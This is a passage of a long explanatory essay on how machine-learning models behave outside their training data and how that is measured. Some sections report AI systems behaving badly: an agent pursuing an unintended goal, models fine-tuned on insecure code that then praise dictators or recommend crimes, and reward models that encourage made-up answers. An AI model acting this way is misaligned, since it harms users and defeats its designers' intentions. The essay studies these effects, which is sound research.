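Step 3 can be strengthened, because smoothness also gives a lower limit on the worst-case error. Suppose every labelled case has the same answer, c. The truth could rise from c at the rate L_truth with distance from the nearest labelled case, or fall from c at the same rate, and both possibilities fit every label. At a distance D, they differ by 2 × L_truth × D, so any prediction must be wrong by at least L_truth × D under one of them. The learner's worst-case error therefore grows with distance.

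This describes the worse of two possible worlds, but a learner faces only one. Step 3 as stated follows only if we also assume that the steeply rising and steeply falling truths are about as likely as a flat one. Anyone who thinks a learner's bias is good will reject that assumption.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) constructs two problems with the same divergence between training and use but very different errors. To illustrate with simple values, suppose the cases are numbers between 0 and 1, and the learner can use only cut-off rules, which answer yes below some point and no above it. The training cases are spread evenly, and their labels are yes below 0.7, no from 0.7 to 0.9, and yes again above 0.9. The best cut-off, at 0.7, is wrong only about the top tenth. In use, all the cases lie above 0.9, so the rule answers no to every one.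 Its error is 100% if the right answer there is still yes, and 0% if it has changed to no. Half the divergence is 0.9 in both problems. Giving the top tenth enough extra weight in training makes the learner answer yes there, which lowers its error to 0% in the first problem and raises it to 100% in the second.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, call the total-variation bound a theoretical foundation for their view that a language model's step-by-step reasoning works only near its training data. According to another theorem in the paper, the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially as a task contains more novel elements. But the proof starts from the assumption that each novel element multiplies the chance of success by a factor below one. This already assumes the decline, so the evidence for it has to come from their experiments.

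### How much has to be assumed

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved that access to unlabelled examples of the new cases does not remove the need for such assumptions. Their learners have labelled examples from the old distribution and unlabelled ones from the new, and the right answer to each case is the same under both distributions. If either λ or the divergence may be large, then for every learner and every sample size there is some problem on which the learner has at least an even chance of getting at least half the new cases wrong. When both are small, their earlier bound applies and even simple learners succeed.

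One of the constructions behind the proof resembles "grue". Suppose the labelled cases are at 0.001, 0.003, 0.005 and so on, all with the answer no, while the new cases are at 0.002, 0.004, 0.006 and so on. The new cases might all be no or all be yes. The training data are the same in both worlds, and any prediction that is right in one is wrong in the other, so the learner's error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%. Every new case is within 0.001 of a labelled one, so a learner can fail completely very close to its data if the truth changes abruptly enough. This is consistent with the smoothness bound, since L_truth would have to be 1,000.

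Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, showed that strong assumptions can still leave an impractical amount of data to collect. In one of their theorems, as Redko and colleagues report it, the learner knows that the new cases either all have the answer yes or all have the answer no. A single labelled new case would settle the matter. The labelled old cases also cover the new ones well, with every new case at least half as likely to turn up among the old. Without any labelled new case, a learner that is to have an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ still needs a total of at least

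√( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) × number of possible cases )

examples. If a case consists of 100 yes-or-no features and ε and δ are both 10%, that is about 870 trillion.

The square root arises because the learner needs a labelled example that matches a new case. Suppose that half of all possible cases are yes and half are no, in no discernible pattern, and that the new cases all come from one of the halves. The labelled examples will be an even mixture of yes and no. They help only when one of them is identical to an unlabelled new case, and such a match becomes likely once the number of cases drawn is about the square root of the number of possible cases, as with shared birthdays in a classroom.

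Assuming smoothness makes this easier, but not enough for data with many dimensions. Redko and colleagues also report a guarantee for the simplest smooth learner, which gives each new case the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. The number of labelled examples it requires is a quantity raised to the power d + 1, where d is the number of dimensions, so the power is 101 for data with 100 dimensions. Photographs have many dimensions, so learning from them would be infeasible if smoothness were the only bias available.

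### Simplicity as the missing assumption

In all these impossibility results, a learner gets no credit for being right in likely worlds and wrong in unlikely ones. The usual reply is that simple worlds deserve more weight. One measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given set of answers. A learner could then halve the weight of a rule for every extra bit in its program. In the interleaved example, "always no" is shorter than "no at odd thousandths, yes at even ones". If the exception adds 20 bits, the learner will favour the plain rule by about a million to one, and it will disfavour "grue" in the same way. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* cites theoretical work showing that a preference for low complexity is enough to learn from any data of low complexity.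 So one general bias could work for a great many problems, even though no bias works for all of them.

This seems a good answer to the no-free-lunch theorem. Science has succeeded with short equations, which is some evidence that our world is closer to the simple kind than to coin flips, and a straight line correctly predicted the temperature well above the balloon's last measurement. It is a weaker defence of learning far from the labelled data, for two reasons.

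One problem is Goodman's. Program length depends on the programming language, and in a language with "grue" and "bleen" as basic terms, the green hypothesis would be longer than the grue one. Changing the language alters all lengths by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters when there is a lot of data. But it can matter a great deal when two rules agree on every label and differ only elsewhere, because more data of the same kind will never separate them.

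The other is that the simplest rule that fits the labels may not be the one people had in mind. In the story of the army's tank detector, brightness and the presence of a tank fitted the labels equally well, and average brightness is much easier to compute than the outline of a tank under a tree. A stronger preference for simple rules would have made that network more likely to detect the weather instead of tanks.

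## What neural networks predict far from their training data

The bounds in the previous section limit what anyone can guarantee about cases far from the labelled ones, but a network still makes predictions there. These predictions depend on the network's design and on which of the many good fits gradient descent reaches. Experiments have found several regular patterns in the predictions, not all of which are consistent with step 3 of the extrapolation argument.

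### Straight lines beyond the data

A neural network consists of many simple units. One common type, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, then adds up the results and a constant called a bias (unrelated to inductive bias). It outputs the total if this is positive and zero otherwise. A graph of one unit's output is flat up to some point and then rises in a straight line. Combining many units gives a graph made of straight pieces joined at finitely many corners, so beyond the last corner the prediction continues in a straight line for ever.

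Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that a network's predictions start to follow a straight line almost as soon as inputs leave the training range. They proved, for very wide two-layer networks trained by gradient descent on squared error, that the slope of the prediction approaches a fixed value along any direction away from the origin (the point where all inputs are zero). The difference from that value shrinks at least as fast as 1/distance. In experiments with other depths and widths, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in predictions outside the training range.

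Suppose a network has learned y = x² perfectly from examples between −1 and 1. At x = 1 the curve has a slope of 2, so an idealised network continues along the tangent there, which is the line 2x − 1:

- at x = 2 it predicts 3, the truth is 4, and the error is 1;
- at x = 3 it predicts 5, the truth is 9, and the error is 4;
- at x = 10 it predicts 19, the truth is 100, and the error is 81.

In general, the error is x² − (2x − 1) = (x − 1)², the square of the distance from the edge of the data. A real network's final slope will only be close to 2, but Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) trained small ReLU networks on a parabola in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, and these networks continued the trend at the edge of their data.

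Step 3 is right about this network, whose errors grow without limit. But Xu and colleagues proved that the same kind of network can be exactly right at any distance if the true relationship is a straight line and the training data extend in every direction from the origin. When one input never varied in training, or some inputs never changed sign, their networks got even straight lines wrong.

A network can also extrapolate on a curved problem if its design supplies the curved part. One example is finding the shortest route through a road map. A standard method, the Bellman–Ford algorithm, repeatedly updates the distance to each town u from the distances to its neighbours v:

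new distance to u = the minimum, over all neighbours v, of (distance to v + length of the road from v to u).

Xu and colleagues trained graph neural networks, which update the numbers stored at each point of a map from those at neighbouring points. When the design included a step that takes the minimum, the trainable part had to learn only addition, which is linear, and the network did well on maps with unfamiliar sizes, layouts and road lengths. When the design used a sum instead, the trainable part had to learn the minimum, and the network did much worse on such maps. The two designs differed less within the training range, so an ordinary held-out test would have shown little of this gap.

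In these successes, people built the right inductive bias into the design without labelling any of the distant cases. Human knowledge can therefore enter a learner through its design as well as through labels, which is a gap in step 1. But this required knowing that finding shortest routes involves taking a minimum, and for most tasks nobody knows what to build in.

Many modern networks also contain layer normalisation, which rescales the activity in a layer to a fixed average and spread. Ziomek and colleagues proved that, in an infinitely wide network trained by gradient descent, one such operation keeps predictions within fixed limits however far the input is from the training data. In the small networks they tested, predictions soon levelled off. These limits prevent absurdly large outputs but do not make the predictions accurate. On the parabola, a prediction that stayed at 1 would be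 wrong by 99 at x = 10, which is worse than the tangent.

Layer normalisation did help with real proteins. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks to predict a measure of protein structure and tested them on proteins larger than any in the training data. Networks with layer normalisation explained about 50% of the variation, compared with 31% for a network without it. All the networks still made larger errors, on average, on larger proteins.

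### Drift towards a constant guess

Images usually become unfamiliar in another way. A sketch of a dog does not have larger pixel values than a photograph of one, so there is no obvious line for a network to continue. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that predictions on such inputs tend to move towards the best constant guess, which is the answer that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, this is a probability of 10% for each class. For a network trained with squared error to predict a number, it is the average of the training labels.

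They trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on less familiar material, such as noisy photographs, sketches, and skin images from patients in other countries. They used a classifier two-sample test to score how unfamiliar each test set was. A score of 0.5 meant that the classifier could not tell the test set from the training data, and 1 meant that it could separate the two perfectly. They also measured how far the network's predictions were from the constant guess, usually by KL divergence. The predictions were generally closer to the constant guess on less familiar test sets. This held for three loss functions and several network designs, including a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

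One of the eight datasets, a set of customer reviews, is weaker evidence than the others. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident about cases they get wrong, so this selection may itself have moved the predictions towards the constant guess.

Their explanation is that each layer multiplies incoming activity by its weights and then adds its biases. In training, the weights come to respond mainly to the few patterns of activity that training inputs produce. An unfamiliar input produces activity largely outside those patterns, so the activity shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends largely on the biases, which are the same for every input. Kang and colleagues found that the activity produced by rotated digits and noisy photographs shrank in the later layers. They also calculated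 what the network would output if the activity at a late layer were zero, and this was close to the best constant guess.

For example, suppose that 80% of the training pictures show cats and 20% show dogs, and that the biases alone give odds of 4 to 1 for a cat, which is +1.39 on a logarithmic scale. A familiar dog picture adds a signal of −5, which lowers the probability of a cat to 2.6%. If the dog is drawn in an unfamiliar style and the signal shrinks to −0.5, the probability of a cat is 71%. With no signal, it is 80%, the share of cats in the training data.

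Errors therefore grow with unfamiliarity, as step 3 predicts, but only up to a limit, whereas the gap between the parabola and its tangent grows without limit. With ten equally common classes, a constant guess is wrong 90% of the time, however far the inputs are from the training data.

Designers can also choose a loss function whose best constant guess is a safe action. In one experiment, a correct classification earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and declining to answer earned nothing. With ten classes, always naming the same class earns an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points, so the best constant policy is to decline. As the test photographs became noisier, an ordinary classifier kept answering, but a network that had learned to predict these rewards from clean photographs declined increasingly often, even though nobody had labelled a noisy photograph for it.

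The answer a language model defaults to on unfamiliar questions depends on how people labelled the unfamiliar questions in its training data. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the model Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. The correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D for familiar questions, but split evenly between B and C for unfamiliar ones. On new questions, the model's answers moved towards an even split between B and C as the material became less familiar. In a similar experiment, the team labelled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", and the model then gave that answer more often to new questions it found unfamiliar. Giving the same number of "I don't know" labels to questions chosen without regard to familiarity did not have this effect.

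The experiments show what kind of errors to expect, but not whether errors grow with unfamiliarity, because the team measured unfamiliarity by how badly the model answered before fine-tuning. The same thing happened with reward models. If all the unfamiliar answers in the training data were correct, the reward model later rated unfamiliar answers as correct even when they were false. In RLHF, such a reward model would encourage a chatbot to make things up.

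### Exceptions and confident errors

The drift towards a constant guess has exceptions. When Kang and colleagues created adversarial inputs by slightly altering handwritten digits to fool a classifier, its predictions moved away from the constant guess and its internal signals grew. Another exception was a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved its estimates towards the constant guess, but adding speckled noise raised them. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

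Unfamiliar text may add misleading signals to a language model as well as weakening useful ones. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into separate features. In a small language model trained on simple stories without typing errors, text with an error in every word activated nearly 30% more features than clean text. In the larger model Llama 3.1 8B, errors in only 5% of the words of exam questions also activated extra features, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. The number of active features is not the same as the strength of the signal, so these results do not directly contradict the earlier explanation. But they do show that the models were not simply falling back on their biases.

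There is also a proof that many classifiers can become extremely confident far from their data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, multiplied every number in an input by a growing factor α. Past the last corner in the network's graph, the score of each class follows a straight line, so the gap between the highest score and the others keeps widening. With two classes and a gap of 0.5α, the probability of the leading class is

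1 / (1 + e^(−0.5α)),

which is 62% when α is 1 and 99.3% when α is 10.

Pixel values have a maximum, so the proof does not apply directly to real photographs. Hein and colleagues therefore tested photographs separately. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of animal and vehicle photographs, gave its chosen class an average probability of 95% on test images from the same collection and 80% on photographs of house numbers. None of its ten classes is a house number, so all its answers for those photographs were wrong.

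This is compatible with the drift that Kang and colleagues found. The classifier's confidence fell from 95% towards the constant guess of 10%, but only to 80%, which would still have badly misled anyone relying on it.

Hein and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the classifier to give equal probabilities to all classes on images of random noise, including noise adjusted to raise its confidence. Its average confidence on house numbers fell to 26%. On CIFAR-100, which contains similar small photographs of other objects, it was still 76%, so the training worked better on images that looked less like the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class and proves that, sufficiently far from the data, this class outweighs all the original ones.

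### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting is a practical test of step 3. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, not from human labels, but a record temperature lies outside the range of their training data for that place. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three leading AI models with a physics-based model from the European weather centre. The AI models were mostly more accurate over all of 2020, but less accurate when the weather broke a record. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which it broke the record, as if each forecast had a soft ceiling, while the physics-based model's errors grew much less.

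Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, replied that even an ideal forecast of the average would show larger errors on hotter days. Suppose the best possible forecast of the average is 38 °C on many days, and the actual temperatures are scattered around it. The forecast is then 3 degrees too low on days that reach 41 °C and 5 degrees too low on days that reach 43 °C. Choosing days by how hot they turned out produces this pattern whether or not the model can extrapolate. The three AI models gave single forecasts, and training on squared error pushes such forecasts towards the average.

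They therefore tested four newer AI systems that give probabilities for a range of outcomes, and scored them on all days, so that false alarms counted as well as missed records. All four scored better than a physics-based system at predicting heat and cold records up to ten days ahead, and for heat their lead grew at temperatures further above the old record. However, much of this lead came from fewer false alarms, and only 28 readings passed the most extreme heat threshold. The results for wind were mixed. When the team scored the forecasts against a different reconstruction of the same weather, three of the AI systems mostly did worse than the physics-based one at the old heat record, but generally did better at temperatures further above it.

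*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) also found an advantage for AI systems but does not rule out limits to their extrapolation. A record is also a poor measure of distance from the training data, because these models learn from the whole globe and a temperature that is new to one town may be ordinary in another. So the growing errors that Zhang and colleagues measured are weaker evidence for step 3 than they first appear.

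### Several rules that fit the same labels

In the story of the army's tank detector, the network correctly extended the wrong pattern. It had learned what researchers call a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data by relying on something other than what people meant. Shortcuts are part of a wider problem called underspecification, in which several rules fit the training data but make different predictions elsewhere.

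In most photographs, an animal's shape and surface texture suggest the same label. Geirhos and colleagues (2019) made pictures that separated the two, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, chose it about 22% of the time. The team then trained the same kind of network on photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. This network chose the shape 81% of the time.

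Chance can also affect which rule a network learns. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on photographs with altered contrast.

A similar ambiguity can affect what a system tries to achieve. In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps through a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully. They called this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system's abilities carry over to new cases but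 it uses them for a goal its designers did not intend. This happened even though the reward signal was correct, as the game's program rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin. Putting the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels made the agent much less likely to miss it.

Failures like this depend on whether the competing rules disagree. When the coin is at the right-hand end, both rules lead to it, so the agent succeeds even in new scenery, as long as it can still find its way. But it may fail even in familiar scenery if the coin is in a side passage. Inductive bias (step 2) explains this much better than distance (step 3) does.

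### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported a case of this in large language models. After they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. They named this effect emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), they found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a set of 48 questions chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

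One explanation is that the original examples fit both an assistant that writes insecure code and one that means harm. When the user requests the same code for course material, it has an innocent purpose, so the examples no longer fit an assistant that means harm.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* offers a possible explanation for why training favours the broader change. It identifies patterns of internal activity, associated with the character a model adopts, that exist before the fine-tuning. Blocking these patterns throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had received no harmful fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Because these experiments changed the patterns directly, they are good evidence that the patterns help to cause the behaviour. Earlier work discussed in *Do Emergent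 Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) had found similar patterns in separately fine-tuned models, which suggests that they are not peculiar to one training run.

The effect varies across questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. Fine-tuning shifted the model's activity in overlapping directions for the training prompts and the unrelated questions. A question about dictators may therefore be quite close to a request for code in the internal patterns that fine-tuning changed, despite their very different subjects.

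## How performance outside the training distribution is measured

A model may be less accurate on unfamiliar cases because they differ from its training data, or because they are harder in themselves, so that even a model trained on them would get many wrong. Only a loss caused by the change of distribution is evidence for step 3 of the extrapolation argument. To measure that loss, researchers have to specify what the model trained on, how the new cases differ, how accurate the model is on cases like its training data, and how hard the new cases are for a model trained on them.

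### Separating the shift from added difficulty

Suppose a model trained at hospital A is right on 90% of that hospital's held-out cases, but on only 70% of the cases at hospital B. Researchers then train a second model of the same design on the same amount of data from hospital B, and it is right on 78% of the cases there. The fall of 20 points splits into two parts:

- added difficulty: 90 − 78 = 12 points;
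- loss from the shift: 78 − 70 = 8 points.

The shift would account for the whole fall if the second model had reached 90%, and for none of it if that model had reached only 70%.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, explains why this reference model matters. One task is to find the heads of wheat plants in photographs of fields. Some regions grow wheat more densely, and crowded heads are harder to pick out no matter where the model's training photographs were taken.

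The reference model needs as many labels from the new distribution as the original model had from the old one, and none of the ten datasets had enough. Where they could, Koh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of old and new data and tested it on new data. This may understate the loss from the shift, because the mixed model has to fit both distributions at once. For other datasets they used the ordinary held-out score, which does not control for difficulty. Some of their results, in per cent, were:

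| Task | What changed | Baseline | In-distribution | After the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | New hospital | Ordinary held-out score | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Completing program code | New code repositories | Ordinary held-out score | 75.4 | 67.9 |
| Finding wheat heads | New fields | Mixed training | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Classifying land use from satellite images, worst region | Later years | Mixed training | 48.6 | 32.3 |

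The wheat and satellite results are better evidence because both models in each comparison were tested on the same kind of images. Three training methods designed to handle shifts between training and test data generally did no better than ordinary training.

These figures do not measure how often a change of distribution lowers performance, because Koh and colleagues deliberately chose datasets where the fall was large. They left out other real shifts that caused no appreciable fall, such as driving scenes from new places and restaurant reviews by new users.

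### A rebuilt test set

A distribution can shift even when researchers try to keep it the same. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes an attempt to build a new ImageNet test set that matched the old one. The researchers took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave crowd workers nearly the same instructions. Image classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the 10,000 new images, and chance could explain only one or two of those points. The best classifier fell from 83% to 72%.

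One suspect was the old test set itself. Researchers had compared their models on the same images for almost a decade, and might have ended up with models that suited those particular images. In that case, recent models should have gained little on the new ones. Instead, the results for all the models lay close to the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points,

so each point gained on the old test set came with slightly more than a point on the new one.

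The classifiers' accuracy depended heavily on which images were chosen. For each candidate photograph, Recht and colleagues recorded the share of workers who agreed that it showed the named object. This share averaged 73% in the new test set. On another test set, built from the photographs with the highest agreement (93% on average), the same classifiers scored about 2 points higher than on the original images. Accuracy on the two new sets differed by about 14 points, although both came from the same pool and had correct labels.

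The new images seem harder rather than further from the training data. Training on part of the new test set could not explain the drop in accuracy either, though there were too few images to change much. But the new images may be harder only for the classifiers. In a small experiment with CIFAR-10, whose test set the team also rebuilt, people did about equally well on the old and new images that the models most often got wrong. The reference therefore has to be another model of the same design rather than a person.

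### Accuracy on the line

Recht and colleagues' straight line also appears beyond rebuilt test sets. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy outside the training distribution against its accuracy inside it. For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a line when both accuracies were plotted on a probit scale, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. For the satellite images, the line accounted for 98% of the variation between models.

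Recht and colleagues had already suggested how such a line could arise. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ and each model a skill s, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the model's accuracy is

Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

The probit scale inverts Φ, so it converts a model's accuracy to the fraction inside Φ, which rises linearly with skill. This is true for both test sets, so on the probit scale, accuracy on one is a linear function of accuracy on the other. If a new test set lowers every model by 0.5 on this scale, a model with 84% accuracy falls to 69%, while one with 98% falls only to 93%. In this explanation, accuracy drops because the new images are harder for every model, and their distance from the training distribution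 has no effect.

Miller and colleagues found signs that both causes contributed. They tested ImageNet-trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 without training them on it. The classifiers' training gave them no advantage on the original CIFAR-10 test images over a later recreation of them. Their accuracy fell less on the recreation than that of models trained on CIFAR-10, but it still fell, so the recreated images were probably also harder.

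The line is also relevant to lsusr's claim that more data widens the region where a network works but does not improve performance beyond it. As Miller and colleagues increased the training data from 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10, the models moved up the same line. More labels from the training distribution thus improved accuracy outside it too, although a gap remained.

The linear relation between accuracy inside and outside the training distribution had clear exceptions from the start. Among models with 95% accuracy on tumour slides from the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the relation, and the line accounted for only 44% of the variation.

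In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues found that among classifiers built on the same pretrained network, those that did better at the training hospitals often did worse at the new one. The researchers also found inverse relations, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets. Earlier studies had usually compared models after a fixed amount of training and put different pretrained networks on one chart. When Teney and colleagues plotted their own results that way, the inverse relation disappeared.

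The earlier example of cows and camels shows how this can happen. A model that relies more on grass and sand will do better on photographs like its training data, and worse when the backgrounds are swapped. Developers who pick the model with the best held-out score may reject the one that would do best in use.

Mistakes in the labels can contribute to an inverse relation between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy outside it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports this relation in experiments with coloured digits, where colour usually indicated the answer, when some training labels were wrong and the networks had memorised them. The usual positive relation returned when the labels were correct, or when training stopped before the networks had memorised the wrong ones.

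A positive relation can also be a product of averaging. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, tested models on chest X-rays from a hospital system that had supplied none of the training data. Over all 71,433 images, the models' accuracy inside and outside the training distribution had a correlation of 0.86. The team then had a program search for images on which the relation reversed, and it found a set of 55,000 with a correlation of −0.60. The reversal also held for models that the team had kept out of the search, an important check because such a search can always turn up an accidental pattern.

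In their most informative comparison for step 3, they picked the images furthest from the training data, as measured by a network trained on captioned pictures. This consistently failed to find the groups with the reversed relation. The important factor was which features went with which labels.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that test sets on which accuracy correlates strongly with accuracy inside the training distribution lack the shifts that would hurt a model relying on shortcuts. That seems right about what those tests can detect, but the shifts in them may still be realistic, since several came from actual cameras and satellites.

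### Whether one test set predicts another

If some models were generally better than others at going beyond their training data, a model that did unexpectedly well on one test unlike its training data should tend to do so on others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues tested this in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), using seven OPT and OLMo2 language models with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "a woman is making music" follows from "a woman is playing the violin", while "the stage is empty" contradicts "a band is on the stage".

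They fine-tuned each model on 32, 64 or 128 examples from one of two large datasets, SNLI (based on image captions) or MNLI (drawn from ten kinds of writing and speech). They then tested it on seven other datasets, including whichever of the two it had not been trained on. Some of these had ordinary sentence pairs from other sources, and three were designed to catch models that rely on superficial cues. They removed pairs with no clear relation either way, so guessing would score 50%.

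After training on 128 SNLI examples, the largest models of both families did well on SNLI and fairly well on MNLI. On two other datasets their results diverged:

- On SciTail, which comes from science exams, OPT 30B scored 76.8% and OLMo2 32B scored 60.7%.
- On PAWS, which contains deceptive paraphrases, OPT 30B scored 49.7% and OLMo2 32B scored 69.6%.

A researcher with only SciTail would conclude that OPT generalises better, and one with only PAWS would conclude the opposite.

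A better model tends to score higher on every test set, so comparing final scores is not enough. Boglioni and colleagues therefore tested copies of each model saved at different stages of fine-tuning. For each shifted test set, they fitted a curve to predict a copy's accuracy on that set from its accuracy on the training distribution. If the curve predicts 70% and the copy scores 75%, the residual is +5 points. They then calculated the correlation between residuals for each pair of test sets.

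The residuals on two test sets could be positively correlated in one model and negatively correlated in another, with no general pattern. The correlations were no more consistent in larger models or in models trained on MNLI instead of SNLI.

The study shows that a good result on one shifted test may add little to the ordinary held-out score as a guide to other shifts. A claim that a model generalises, or fails to, should therefore be limited to that kind of shift if it rests on one such test. The study does not show that results on different test sets are unrelated, since the method deliberately removes the part of their relationship that comes from in-distribution accuracy. It also covers only one task, small fine-tuning sets and models well below the current frontier.

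The results for SciTail and PAWS are also hard to reconcile with step 3. OPT and OLMo2 learned the task from the same collection of examples, but they differed on which test set was harder. If errors depended only on distance from those examples, the same test set should have been harder for both. However, the models had been trained on different texts before fine-tuning, and one test set may have been closer to the texts used for one of them.

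### Why language models are hard to measure

To know whether a question is out-of-distribution, researchers need to know the training distribution. Most developers of leading language models do not publish their training data. OLMo2's developers published theirs, but Boglioni and colleagues found this large collection harder to search than they had expected, and their indirect tests for whether the models had seen the test questions were mostly inconclusive. Image models trained on web data raise the same problem. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that standard tests of new domains are too easy for these models, possibly because the test images were in the training data.

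Test questions and their answers also circulate online, and when they enter the training data, a model can score well by recalling them. Researchers call this contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a direct test for it, in which researchers gave a model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test set with their answers, and reproduced the misspelling "examble" from one programming problem.

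By this method, the model had memorised 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a widely used programming test. Its average over 20 tests was 85.2%, the highest of four models. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, that average fell to 68.6%, the lowest of the four, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. The corrected score is too low if a model could have solved some leaked questions anyway, and too high if it had memorised questions but did not write them out.

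*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that deleting exact copies of test questions from the training data can still leave paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic examples based on the questions.

### Remedies and what they leave open

**Newer questions.** The tests LiveBench and LiveCodeBench keep adding recent questions, because a model cannot have memorised a question written after its training ended. But a recent question may closely resemble an old one, and a new question from a familiar source still falls within what humans have confirmed. The questions also stop being useful once later models train on them, and scores from different years may not be comparable because one year's questions may be harder than another's.

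Researchers can instead alter questions that models may already know. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* ran both versions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% on the originals to 68.0% on the altered tasks. The model may have learned the original tasks too specifically, but the changes may also have made them harder. A reference model trained on the altered tasks would help distinguish these explanations, though training one would be expensive.

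Altering a question also may not remove all the benefit of contamination. Each programming task in *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) had four possible values, and an arbitrary pairing between a code and a value determined the right one. Singh trained two copies of each model, showing each copy the pairings for a different half of the tasks. Models that hadn't seen a task's pairing were right about 25% of the time, as expected from guessing. Having seen it raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. The benefit was still 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh reworded the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points when the names and structure of the data changed too.

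Singh's pairings are a small synthetic world, a set of facts or rules invented for the test. Researchers who build one know exactly what the model could have learned about it, and can choose how far the test goes beyond that. But they cannot rule out that the model has practised the same kind of reasoning on other material. Results in an invented world may also be a poor guide to performance in real use. Koh and colleagues give a similar warning about artificial changes to images.

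**Private test sets.** Organisers can keep test questions secret, as the ARC-AGI organisers do with some of their puzzles. This makes memorisation less likely, but developers can still train on thousands of similar questions, which brings the secret ones closer to the training distribution. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the answers are right or whether the secret questions are harder than the public ones.

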